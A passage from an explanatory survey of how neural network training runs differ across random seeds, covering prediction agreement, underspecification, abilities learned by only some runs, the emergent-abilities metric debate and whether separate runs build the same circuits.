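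Within each size, the ten models had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests. Van der Wal and colleagues looked for runs more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size, using four tests on which every size did better than chance. They found only two, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model. These were also the only runs with loss spikes (sudden jumps in the loss during training).

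In the two outlier runs, statistics of the weights, such as their average size and variance, became unusual before the scores did. Van der Wal and colleagues used these statistics to sort each run's checkpoints (saved copies of the model) into five states. Stable runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers entered one state early, skipped the next and later returned to a state they had already left. The statistics were not a practical early warning, however, because predicting the final score reliably required data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps.

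Two of the ten runs at the largest size were unstable, compared with none of the 40 at smaller sizes. That is too few unstable runs to establish a trend, but it shows that an occasional run can have a large drop even when the normal runs differ little.

### Agreement on individual answers

Models with similar scores often give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

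κ = (a − e) / (1 − e).

Here a is the share of questions on which two models choose the same option, and e is the share on which they would do so by chance, given how often each model picks each option. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. At the end of training, κ between models of the same size trained with different seeds was only about 0.5. If each model picks each of four options equally often, e is 0.25, so κ = 0.5 means the models agree on 62.5% of questions.

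Two runs can disagree this much and still have similar scores. Suppose each answers 60% of questions correctly, with 50% that both get right and another 10% that only that run gets right. If chance decides which run gets which of the questions they disagree on, their scores on a 1,000-question test will typically differ by about 1.4 percentage points, even though neither model is better. Such chance differences may account for part of the benchmark variation in *Physics of Language Models*, where scores were relatively stable on HellaSwag, one of the larger benchmarks.

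Agreement between seeds, measured by kappa, peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models agreed early on because they all began with the same wrong default answers. Over the rest of training, each model's answers moved closer to its own final answers but no closer to those of other seeds.

### Divergence token by token

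A multiple-choice answer reveals only which option a model prefers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared complete next-token predictions from five PolyPythias seeds at each size, on 4,662 tokens of held-out text. For each token, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models:

D = Σ p(s) log(p(s) / q(s)),

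where p(s) and q(s) are the two models' probabilities for a possible next token s, and the sum runs over all such tokens. D is zero if the predictions are identical.

Two models can have equal losses and still make different predictions. Suppose two words are equally likely to follow a phrase. A model that gives them probabilities of 60% and 40% has the same loss, 0.714 nats, as a model that gives them 40% and 60%, but the KL divergence between the two models is 0.081 nats.

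Fehlauer and colleagues found that the average divergence between seeds goes through four phases.

| Training steps | Divergence between seeds | State of the models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Nearly constant | Every token gets almost the same probability |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | Predictions match overall token frequencies and mostly ignore context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Predictions begin to depend on context |
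| After 2,000 | Falls slowly in larger models, levels off in the smallest | Use of context continues to improve |

The runs are most alike around step 256, when all of them are still poor models. By then they have learned how common each token is, which is nearly the same in any large sample of the text. They then begin to use context, but at first each run does so differently. The loss falls throughout, even in the third phase, when the models become less alike.

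Reconvergence begins at about the time that induction heads form. These are attention heads in a transformer that continue patterns from earlier in the text. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may stabilize training, but their only evidence is that the two events coincide.

Larger models reconverge faster, while the smallest end training about as far apart as they began, so agreement on individual predictions improves with size in this collection. That trend may not hold when larger models also get more data. Every PolyPythias model trained on the same amount of text, and in the solvable model of Bordelon and colleagues, outputs do not converge across seeds if the data grow in proportion to the network. The 410-million-parameter results also include seed 3, one of the two unstable runs.

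The models reconverge unevenly across words. Agreement between seeds on frequent tokens stays high from the third phase onward. On rare tokens, the models diverge sharply and end up further apart than before training, when all their predictions were nearly uniform. They converge more on function words, such as determiners, pronouns and prepositions, than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. Function words are also more frequent, but a regression that included these properties together supported the main results. Agreement is also strong on tokens that the final model can predict almost with certainty.

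The loss on rare tokens falls in every run, but the models' predictions for these tokens still differ across seeds. Most of this difference doesn't show up in the overall loss, because each rare token seldom appears in the text over which the loss is averaged.

The same four phases appear when the models choose between grammatical and ungrammatical versions of a sentence. The last two phases also appear in MultiBERTs, a collection of repeated training runs of the language model BERT. Its public checkpoints start too late to show the first two. However, all the text was English, and the fastest changes came while the learning rate was still rising from its low initial value, which may have affected their timing.

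### Why differences cancel on ordinary test data

Small image classifiers take little enough compute to train thousands of times, so they show in much more detail how individual disagreements add up. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, used them to argue that variance between runs is largely harmless on ordinary test data. In the main experiment, Jordan trained a classifier with 60,000 different seeds and tested each model on the same 10,000 images. Average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149%, and the best seeds exceeded 95%.

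Jordan split the test images into two halves and found that the quarter of runs with the highest accuracy on one half were only 0.02 percentage points more accurate than average on the other. The lucky seeds had not produced better classifiers, so an engineer who repeats training and keeps the model with the best test score gains almost nothing on new images.

The luck averages out because errors on different images are nearly independent across runs. In one pair of images, 36.2% of runs classified the first correctly and 60.7% the second. If these outcomes were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and the actual share was 21.83%. When all errors are independent, the variance of accuracy on n images is

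(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ),

where εᵢ is the share of runs that get image i wrong. This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145%, almost the whole of the observed 0.149%. From the small excess in variance, Jordan estimated how much the runs would differ on an unlimited supply of similar images, and found a standard deviation of only 0.033%. This is the same cancellation that makes the loss concentrate when a network learns many abilities independently.

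For classifiers with two classes, Jordan could predict the test-set variance from the error rate because the runs are approximately calibrated. Among images that a share q of runs label as cats, about a share q really are cats. The average error rate on these images is then 2q(1 − q), while the variance across runs on each image is q(1 − q), or half as much. The variance of test accuracy is therefore about the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test images. With an error rate of 5% on 10,000 images, accuracy should have a standard deviation of about 0.16 percentage points, even if every seed is equally good.

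Jordan's conclusion is about average accuracy. Which images a model gets wrong still depends on its seed, and this matters to anyone who relies on its answer to a particular input.

### Tests unlike the training data

The differences stop canceling when many test examples depend on the same feature of a model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found an extreme case in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the runs began with the same pretrained weights, and the fine-tuning seed changed only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final classifier.

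The 100 models behaved very similarly on ordinary test sentences. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and an average pair gave the same label to 93.1% of examples. If the three labels were equally common, that agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.9, well above the 0.5 in PolyPythias. The tasks differ, but the models' shared pretraining probably contributed to the higher agreement.

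McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, where simple shortcuts give wrong answers. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This fails when the subject and object are swapped, since "the judge thanked the banker" does not imply "the banker thanked the judge". Accuracy on such sentences ranged from 0% to 66% across the fine-tuning seeds.

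Independent errors cannot produce such a range. On a test of 1,000 sentences, they would give a standard deviation of at most 1.6 percentage points, and 100 runs would typically span about 8 points. Here the errors share a cause. A model that relies on the shortcut gets nearly all the swapped sentences wrong, while one that uses word order can get many of them right. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that found these two kinds of model in separate low-loss regions of weight space, an example of runs splitting into clusters. Scores on the ordinary test could not distinguish the two kinds because few of its sentences expose the shortcut.

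D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training recipe is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Those models may behave differently outside that distribution, and nothing in the recipe favors one over another, so the outcome depends on the seed. This differs from a flaw in the data that rewards a shortcut, such as surgical ink marks around cancerous skin lesions in training photographs, because every run would tend to learn that shortcut.

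D'Amour and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, with 50 different seeds and fine-tuned a larger one, BiT, 30 times from the same pretrained weights. They tested both on the standard ImageNet test set, corrupted versions of its images, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives mean accuracy and the standard deviation across runs, in percentage points.

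| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

For ResNet-50, the relative variance was several thousand times as large on pixelated images as on standard ones. A run's accuracy on standard images also did little to predict its accuracy on corrupted ones. Two ResNet-50 runs disagreed on average on 16% of standard images and 51% of ObjectNet images. BiT's extensive pretraining reduced these figures to 6% and 25%, but the spread in BiT's accuracy across runs was still about five times as large on ObjectNet as on comparable standard images.

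D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a large version of BERT with five different seeds, then fine-tuned each model with 20 more. The pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed both affected how much the finished models relied on gender stereotypes.

These findings are compatible with Jordan's, because Jordan's argument applies to test data from the training distribution. Jordan also trained 1,000 ImageNet classifiers and estimated that the standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 0.034% on images from that distribution, after removing test-set noise. For sketches of the same objects it was 0.257%, more than seven times as large. Jordan could not explain the increase, but underspecification is a plausible reason. Training on photographs pushes every run toward similar accuracy on photographs but does not determine how a model handles sketches.

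Runs do not always differ much on shifted data, however. A standard deviation of 0.257% is still small, and so are those for altered brightness. The widest range came from a test that isolated a single shortcut, where runs could differ almost completely. On a broad benchmark, such a difference would be averaged with many others and have less effect on the score. Behavior on unusual inputs, such as which odd requests a model refuses, could vary a little across seeds, as with altered brightness, or a lot, as with the shortcut.

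Jordan also found large differences in quality between runs when training was short or unstable. After four passes through the training images, the estimated standard deviation in accuracy on new images was 0.52%, about 16 times the value after 64 passes. Fine-tuning BERT on a small dataset gave a standard deviation of 2.08% for the large version and 0.21% for the smaller one. The result for short training is a reason for caution about language models, which often see most of their pretraining text only once.

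### The largest repeated runs

Most comparisons of pretraining methods use only one run per configuration at large model sizes. *SPICE* does so even for models with 134 and 551 million parameters, to leave more compute for tuning the training settings.

Evidence from repeated runs becomes scarcer as models grow. PolyPythias has ten pretraining seeds at 410 million parameters and *Physics of Language Models* has eight at 1.3 billion, but *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* has only three at 3 billion, and *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* has three at 3.1 billion. The largest set that van der Wal and colleagues list is from 2024, when Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models with the Llama 2 architecture on 210 billion tokens. Each of those runs took about 12 times as much compute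 as the largest PolyPythias runs. Madaan and colleagues had not released the checkpoints, so other researchers could not check whether the token-level disagreements persist at that size.

Three runs are also too few to reliably detect occasional failures. In the study of orthogonality constraints, training of one 1.3-billion-parameter configuration diverged (broke down) for one of the three seeds and finished normally for the other two. If a recipe fails one time in ten, there is a 73% chance that three runs will all succeed, and a 35% chance that ten will.

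## Abilities that some runs learn and others do not

McCoy and colleagues' models differed so widely on swapped sentences because nearly every answer depended on the same shortcut. Scores for a single ability can vary between runs for the same reason. Near the model size where an ability first becomes learnable, some runs of a recipe learn it and others fail almost completely, so the distribution of scores is bimodal. As models grow, the share of successful runs usually rises gradually until nearly all succeed, but a plot with one run per size can show a sudden jump.

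### Adding longer numbers than in training

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from scratch to add whole numbers. Training problems had at most 35 digits and test problems had 40, so a model could solve the test problems only if its method carried over to longer numbers. To make this feasible, they had the models write answers from the last digit to the first and included hints in the text that marked the digits' positions. They trained each model size with 200 seeds. One series of models varied the depth from 1 to 12 layers, and another varied the width from 1 to 12 attention heads per layer. An attention head is a part of a transformer that gathers information from selected earlier tokens.

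None of the smallest models could add 40-digit numbers. Once the models had three layers, or two heads per layer, some runs did very well while others still failed. As the models grew further, the share of runs that solved more than 20% of the test problems gradually rose, and so did the average accuracy of those runs.

The most common score changed much more abruptly, staying near zero while most runs failed and jumping once most succeeded. A rise in the share of successful runs from 45% to 55% is small, but it switches the most common outcome from failure to success. The mean rises more smoothly, but it can lie between the clusters of failed and successful runs, at a score that few runs get.

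The relative variance R is enormous in this range. If a share q of runs succeeds with equal scores and the rest score zero, the earlier formula for K abilities applies with K = 1 and reduces to

R = (1 − q) / q,

which is 1 when half the runs succeed, compared with about 0.000001 for the loss of some of the language models described earlier. At q = 0.99, R has fallen to 0.01. Even an all-or-nothing ability therefore becomes predictable once models are well above the size at which it is first learnable.

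Zhao and colleagues distinguish this minimum size from the size at which most runs succeed. An engineer who trained one model per size would probably notice only the larger size, and might wrongly conclude that smaller models lacked the capacity to learn the ability. Some models do lack that capacity. In a second task, counting upward from one number to another, one-layer models were almost perfect at the training lengths, but none could count much further, however wide it was.

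Most published scaling curves show one run per size, so chance determines where a jump appears. Suppose 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of runs succeed at five successive sizes. A series with one run at each size has a 57% chance of showing a single clean jump from failure to success, which could fall between any two neighboring sizes. There is a 41% chance that a larger model fails after a smaller one has succeeded. Zhao and colleagues found both sudden and nearly straight curves among their 250 seeds for the counting task. Using the same seed at every size does not help, because it gives unrelated starting weights to models of different sizes.

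### Multiple-choice answers and English questions

Pretraining a large language model 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues simulated repeated runs. They took a model with 0.5 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and replaced its final attention layer and its output layer with random weights. They then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news articles and practice questions for MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture.

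| Share of MMLU questions in the training mix | Accuracy across seeds |
|---|---|
| 5% | Near 0% in most runs |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| Above 20% | Around 25% or more in every run |

Guessing gives 25%, and a model can score lower only by failing to produce a valid option. The runs in the two clusters therefore differ mainly in whether they relearned the answer format, although the better runs also recovered some knowledge. A larger Qwen2.5 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had no failure cluster at a 10% share, but its runs split into clusters at smaller shares. It also trained for five passes through the data, compared with two for the smaller model, so size may not explain the whole difference.

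The distribution of training loss across the 80 seeds had a single, nearly symmetric peak and showed no sign of this split, probably because the answer format affects only a small fraction of the tokens. This is the clearest case so far of a quantity that varies little across runs while an ability varies greatly in the same runs.

However, these runs all started with the same pretrained lower layers, taken from a model that could already answer multiple-choice questions. The experiment therefore measured how reliably a damaged model regains an ability, which may differ from how reliably independently pretrained models acquire it.

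In the third experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on simple English sentences and tested whether they could turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, so that "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary, which in this sentence is wrongly "doesn't". Both rules gave the same answer for every question in the training data, so a model could score nearly 100% on ordinary test sentences with either one. On sentences where the rules give different answers, a model that follows the correct rule scores 100% and one that follows the simpler rule scores 0%.

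With three layers, the 80 seeds' scores on the distinguishing sentences formed one cluster around 70%, and the models applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%. Adding layers made each model more consistent but increased the differences between models. If 70% of the six-layer runs had learned the correct rule, their mean score would have matched that of the three-layer runs, even though no six-layer model behaved like a three-layer one.

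The training text also included statements for the models to copy, some of which had a nested structure that favors the correct rule. When 10% of these statements were nested, the mean score rose from near zero to about 80%, but individual seeds still scored either 0% or 80–100%. Some runs learned the wrong rule even when all the statements were nested. Unlike the failed addition runs, these runs had learned a consistent method that fit the training questions perfectly. The recipe was underspecified in D'Amour and colleagues' sense.

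### Attention patterns that form abruptly

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the ten Pythia runs per size that van der Wal and colleagues had studied to look for the mechanism in ordinary pretraining. For a given prompt, they searched each run for the first checkpoint whose top prediction was the correct next token.

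One prompt contained a sequence of numbers followed by the same sequence with its last number missing. All ten runs learned to complete it at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some runs at smaller sizes had not by the end of training. The training step at which runs succeeded varied widely within each size, but larger models succeeded earlier on average. Three other tasks followed the same trend. The hardest was naming the correct person in a sentence about two people, which most runs could not do even at around 124 million parameters.

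Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose abruptly between consecutive checkpoints. The attention patterns changed in the same interval. In the number task, two heads that had spread their attention almost evenly became specialized. One now attended to the preceding token and the other to the part of the earlier sequence that the model had to copy. Such patterns are sparse, meaning that each token attends to only a few of the tokens before it.

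To test whether these patterns caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues recorded where each head attended in the first successful checkpoint. They then ran the preceding checkpoint on the same prompt and forced one head at a time to use its recorded pattern, without changing any weights. This identified the 16 heads whose patterns most increased the probability of the correct token. Forcing all 16 at once recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. The earlier checkpoint therefore mainly lacked the right attention patterns for the task.

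The size of this effect may be somewhat inflated, because the experimenters used the same prompt to choose the heads and to measure their effect. Different prompts for the same task also became solvable at different steps. In seven runs at the largest size, however, the important heads for one copying prompt overlapped with those for another nearly five times as much as chance would predict, so the heads seem to serve the task in general as well as the particular prompt. This overlap does not show whether separate runs build the same circuit for a task.

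Natural text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial tasks that have one. In one task, the model saw 16 random bits and had to produce 16 new ones. Each new bit was the parity of three particular input bits (1 if an odd number of them were 1, and 0 otherwise). The loss stayed flat for long periods and then fell in steps. In one step they examined closely, two heads jointly found the three inputs for one output bit. Models trained from different seeds learned the output bits in different orders and at different times.

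When the researchers pushed every head toward the correct pattern from the start, the model learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once. The hard part was therefore finding the right bits, since calculating their parity was easy. Longer inputs made the search much harder. With 32 input bits, the models made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, except on the simplest patterns.

Parity also helps explain why learning is so abrupt. A model that has found two of the three relevant bits still can't predict the output better than chance, because the third bit is equally likely to reverse the answer or leave it unchanged. Partial progress therefore hardly lowers the loss, and gradient descent gets little signal until a head happens to come close to the full pattern. Small random differences between runs can then determine how long that takes.

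The evidence comes from quite simple tasks and models with at most 410 million parameters. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether more complex abilities in larger models depend on attention patterns in the same way.

### Why size turns luck into near certainty

A larger network has more places in which to find a rare solution. Suppose that each of N attention heads has an independent 1% chance of finding the pattern that an ability requires, and that one success is enough. The probability that a run learns the ability is

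q = 1 − 0.99^N.

This is 63% with 100 heads and 98% with 400. With 1,600 heads, only about one run in ten million fails. The relative variance falls from 0.58 at 100 heads to 0.02 at 400. If it fell as 1/N, as in Brout's argument, it would be 0.14 at 400.

*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) studies this kind of search in a setting simple enough for proofs. The network's task is like predicting whether a light bulb is on from the positions of n switches. Only k of the switches control the bulb, and flipping any one of those k turns it on or off. The network has to find all k, and no smaller group of switches gives any clue.

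They prove a limit on how lucky gradient descent can be. For a network with r parameters that takes T training steps on m examples, the probability of making any progress on the hardest tasks of this kind is at most about

2rTm / C(n, k),

ignoring logarithmic factors and assuming worst-case errors in the gradient. Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k switches from n. Network size, training time and data are therefore interchangeable in this bound, and doubling any one of them doubles the limit on the chance of success.

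The theory also describes what makes a network's random starting connections lucky. Suppose there are 100 switches, four of which matter, and each neuron starts with connections to a random 20. About one neuron in 800 is connected to all four relevant switches. Such a neuron needs roughly 125 times fewer examples to identify them than one connected to every switch, because it has fewer irrelevant inputs. Edelman and colleagues compare these neurons to winning lottery tickets. The chance of having at least one is about 63% for a network with 800 neurons and about 98% for one with 3,200.

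Across about 200,000 training runs, with networks of 10 to 100,000 neurons and datasets of 100 to a million examples, wider networks succeeded more often, needed fewer examples and learned in fewer steps. This also held for ordinary starting weights, which connect every neuron to every input and which the proofs do not cover. The benefit of width depends on neurons changing what they respond to during training. In the very wide networks that theorists treat as having fixed features, extra width does not reduce the number of examples needed.

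Baherwani and colleagues suggest that attention heads search for patterns in a similar way. In their artificial tasks, adding heads consistently lowered the final loss. With the total width fixed at 128, a model with 128 heads of size 1 could still learn the parity task. On a task where heads also had to store information about the context, these heads learned much more slowly, so splitting the width among more heads stopped helping beyond some point.

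The calculation with 1% chances assumes that the heads succeed or fail independently and that the candidates compete with nothing else. Real training may violate both assumptions. If an unstable period early in training prevents every head from succeeding in 5% of runs, adding heads cannot raise the success rate above 95%. In the question task, a larger model probably has more ways to find the wrong rule as well as the right one, which may be why some of the six-layer models still scored 0%.

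Larger models or more data can make a run less likely to succeed. In the counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that mean accuracy first fell and then rose as they widened the models. Successful runs kept improving with width, but fewer runs succeeded over part of the range. Baherwani and colleagues found that adding layers made the parity task harder to learn. In some of the experiments by Edelman and colleagues, more data lowered the success rate.

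However large a model is, there can still be some abilities that it learns in only some training runs, as in the earlier calculation with many abilities. A model with 400 heads is almost certain to learn an ability that each head has a 1% chance of learning, but it has only a 63% chance of learning a harder ability for which the chance per head is 0.25%.

### Whether sudden abilities are artifacts of the metric

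These experiments bear on an older dispute about whether abilities appear suddenly as language models grow. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, define an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so no one could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In a well-known example from a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1% on three-digit addition, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%.

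*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many sudden jumps in ability as models get larger come from how researchers score answers. If a correct answer has L tokens and a model gets each one right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^L. As p rises in equal steps with model size, from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score on five-token answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, so the ability seems to appear suddenly even though the model improves steadily on each token.

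"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used the arithmetic of GPT-3 models to test whether apparent jumps in ability come from how performance is measured. When scoring counted wrong tokens instead of requiring an exact match, the jumps gave way to steadier improvement. With more test problems, even the small models performed slightly above chance. The paper also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, and found that more than 92% of its claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which give full credit or none. It concluded that some claimed cases were artifacts but did not rule out real emergence.

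Critics reply that smoother metrics do not always measure what matters. Berti and colleagues point out that an answer of 2724 instead of 9724 has only one wrong token but is off by 7,000. Some jumps also survive a change of metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability that models gave to the correct option on MMLU and a similar Chinese benchmark. This probability stayed near chance until the pretraining loss fell below a threshold, then began to rise. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer with too few layers cannot solve under any metric.

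The work on seeds compares many runs at one model size instead of single runs at several sizes. The choice of metric still matters, because a steep metric can make one cluster of runs look like two. If runs get between 95% and 99.9% of tokens right, the share of 40-token answers they get entirely right would range from about 13% to 96%. Zhao and colleagues therefore checked whether their clusters remained under continuous metrics.

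The addition runs still formed two clusters when measured by the highest loss on any token in each answer, averaged over the test problems. For MMLU, the measure was the negative log probability of the answers, and at the 10% mixture a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution at p < 0.001. In some settings, this measure also revealed clusters among poor runs that accuracy had merged, because a model that is nearly right and one that is far off both get zero accuracy.

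The addition result is weaker evidence than the MMLU result, because a continuous metric can still be steep and scoring an answer by its worst token exaggerates occasional errors. The MMLU result is harder to attribute to the metric, since it uses the same kind of quantity as the training loss, whose distribution across runs had only one peak. The Pythia experiments add evidence from inside the network. The probability of one token rose abruptly during training, and copying attention patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one produced most of the rise.

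Metric choice can account for many of the jumps in published scaling curves, but it does not explain why some runs learn an ability and others do not. The remaining jumps can be real in each run and still reflect a probability of success that changes smoothly with model size. This is consistent with a comparison described by Berti and colleagues, in which Sun and Wang (2025) analyzed thousands of public language models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transitions in the average trend with size. But those models came from many different training recipes, and broad benchmarks combine many abilities, so the smooth averages do not establish that seeds were responsible.

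Zhao and colleagues conclude that to predict a larger model's score on a task that only some runs learn, a forecaster needs to estimate both the chance that a run succeeds and how well successful runs perform. One run per model size gives almost no information about the chance of success.

### How far the likeness to a critical point holds

Runs near a threshold resemble Wiseman and Domany's magnets near their critical point. Each magnet had its own transition temperature. Similarly, the step at which a run learns an ability varies between runs, and some runs end before reaching that step.

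Networks are less like magnets in how R changes with size. A magnet can be made larger while staying at its critical temperature, where R does not vanish, but making a network larger moves it past the threshold. For any one ability, R is large over a limited range of sizes and then usually falls toward zero, so this is not a failure of self-averaging in the physicist's sense.

A closer comparison would treat the training mixture as the temperature. In the magnets, doubling a sample's length reduced the spread in transition temperatures by a factor of about 2.8. An experimenter could check whether the range of mixtures in which runs disagree also narrows as models grow, and how fast. The Qwen experiments are not enough to test this, because they cover only two model sizes, which were trained for different lengths of time.

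The two separate clusters also look more like a first-order transition than a critical point. In a first-order transition, such as the freezing of water, two distinct states can exist under the same conditions with little in between. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) develops this comparison mathematically for grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to generalize long after it has fit its training data. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) argues that researchers need to measure the formation of a specific structure inside the network to make such comparisons precise, as physicists do with magnetization. The attention patterns in the Pythia models are one candidate for this structure.

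Freezing also suggests why timing is random. Water cooled below its freezing point can stay liquid until a large enough crystal happens to form somewhere, a process called nucleation. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) proposes a rate law of this type for the emergence of abilities. In the simplest version, crystals form at a constant rate c per unit of volume, and the chance that a volume V has frozen by time t is

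1 − e^(−cVt).

This formula is almost the same as the one for many heads that each have a small chance, but it also includes time. It implies that larger volumes freeze earlier on average, just as larger Pythia models acquire abilities earlier.

It also implies that freezing times have a standard deviation as large as their mean, but the timing of some abilities varies far less than that. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) trained models with three pretraining seeds in each of six configurations, and within each configuration the induction heads formed at nearly the same step. By contrast, *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) found that the step at which models learned harder tasks typically differed by 300 to 3,600 steps across three training seeds, although models always learned easy tasks before hard ones.

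## Whether different runs build the same circuits and features

Two runs that learn the same ability may carry it out differently. Most studies in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how networks work internally, examine a single trained model, so their findings apply more widely only if other runs work similarly. The hypothesis that other runs do work similarly is called universality.

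Universality can mean that networks share a function, an algorithm or the location of their parts. Two runs compute the same function if they give the same output for every input, and they use the same algorithm if they also reach that output by the same steps. For example, one program could test whether a number is divisible by nine by dividing it, and another by adding up its digits, and their answers would always match. Two runs could also follow the same steps in different neurons.

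Models from different runs can be much more alike in their behavior than in how they work internally. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained five small transformers to track nested brackets, and all five did so almost perfectly. McCann then disabled ten components in each model, one at a time, and measured how much performance dropped. Even after McCann matched attention heads across models, these effects correlated only moderately between models (0.52 to 0.69). Correlations based on ten components are rough estimates, but the models clearly did not depend on their parts in the same way.

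### Why neuron labels do not carry over

Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes, because the next layer adds up the same contributions in a different order. This is called permutation symmetry. A layer with n neurons has n! equivalent arrangements, which is more than 3.6 million for ten neurons. Attention heads within a layer have the same symmetry.

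Every neuron in a layer starts with weights drawn from the same distribution, so training is equally likely to produce any ordering of the same neurons. Even if two runs learned exactly the same set of neurons, on average only one neuron would be in the same position in both, however large the layer.

To remove this trivial difference, researchers run both models on the same text, measure how similar each neuron's activations in one model are to those of every neuron in the other, and find the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm is a standard method for finding this matching efficiently. A simpler option is to match each neuron to the most similar one in the other model, even if two neurons then match the same one.

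A comparison of residual streams between runs has to allow for rotations as well as reorderings of the coordinates. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. Apart from some details of normalization, rotating all the activations in the stream and adjusting the surrounding weights to compensate would leave the outputs unchanged, so individual coordinates have no fixed meaning.

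### Information and attention heads that recur

Separate runs learn to represent much the same information about language. Van der Wal and colleagues tested their PolyPythias models with probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of a word or text from a model's activations. The probes covered seven properties, including part of speech, named entities and sentiment. At each model size, probe performance followed a similar course across the ten pretraining seeds, beginning to improve around step 1,000 and mostly leveling off by step 10,000. Because the researchers fitted new probes to each model, the result doesn't show whether the runs stored this information in the same directions.

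Induction heads also formed at nearly the same step across seeds in the experiments described earlier. Van der Wal and colleagues note that other studies place several kinds of circuit in the same early period of training, between about 2 and 10 billion tokens, but they did not look for these circuits in each of their own runs. An induction head in every run would be evidence of a shared algorithm, though permutation symmetry means it could be a different head in the layer each time.

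*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found similar agreement in overall structure across four training seeds of a small language model. The paper maps tokens according to how sensitive the parts of the model are to them. All four maps had the same broad layout, including a projecting "fin" of spacing tokens. The fin formed differently across seeds, though, and some tokens broke away from the main body along the way in only two of them. The researchers examined only one seed closely and do not know why the seeds differed.

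The most systematic comparison of attention heads found more agreement between runs near the start and end of a network than in the middle. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 configurations of small language models, with 50 seeds for most configurations and five for the largest, which had 124 million parameters. For each head, they recorded the attention weight from every token to every earlier one, then searched the same layer of another run for the head with the most similar pattern. Both models process the same tokens, so the patterns can be compared without a rotation.

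In one eight-layer model, the average similarity between a head and its best match in another run was close to 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Similarity was also lower on longer prompts. Part of the difference between layers may come from how similarity was measured. Heads in the early and late layers resembled one another within a single model, so there were many good candidates for the best match, whereas heads in the middle layers were more distinctive.

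The residual stream was more similar across seeds than the attention heads that write to it, by a measure that ignores rotations. Different sets of heads can thus add up to a similar total, much as two models can make different errors but have the same accuracy. Bali and colleagues also found that switching from the Adam training algorithm to AdamW, which keeps weights smaller, made heads in the deeper models considerably more consistent across seeds and hardly changed the loss.

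### Different algorithms and few matching neurons

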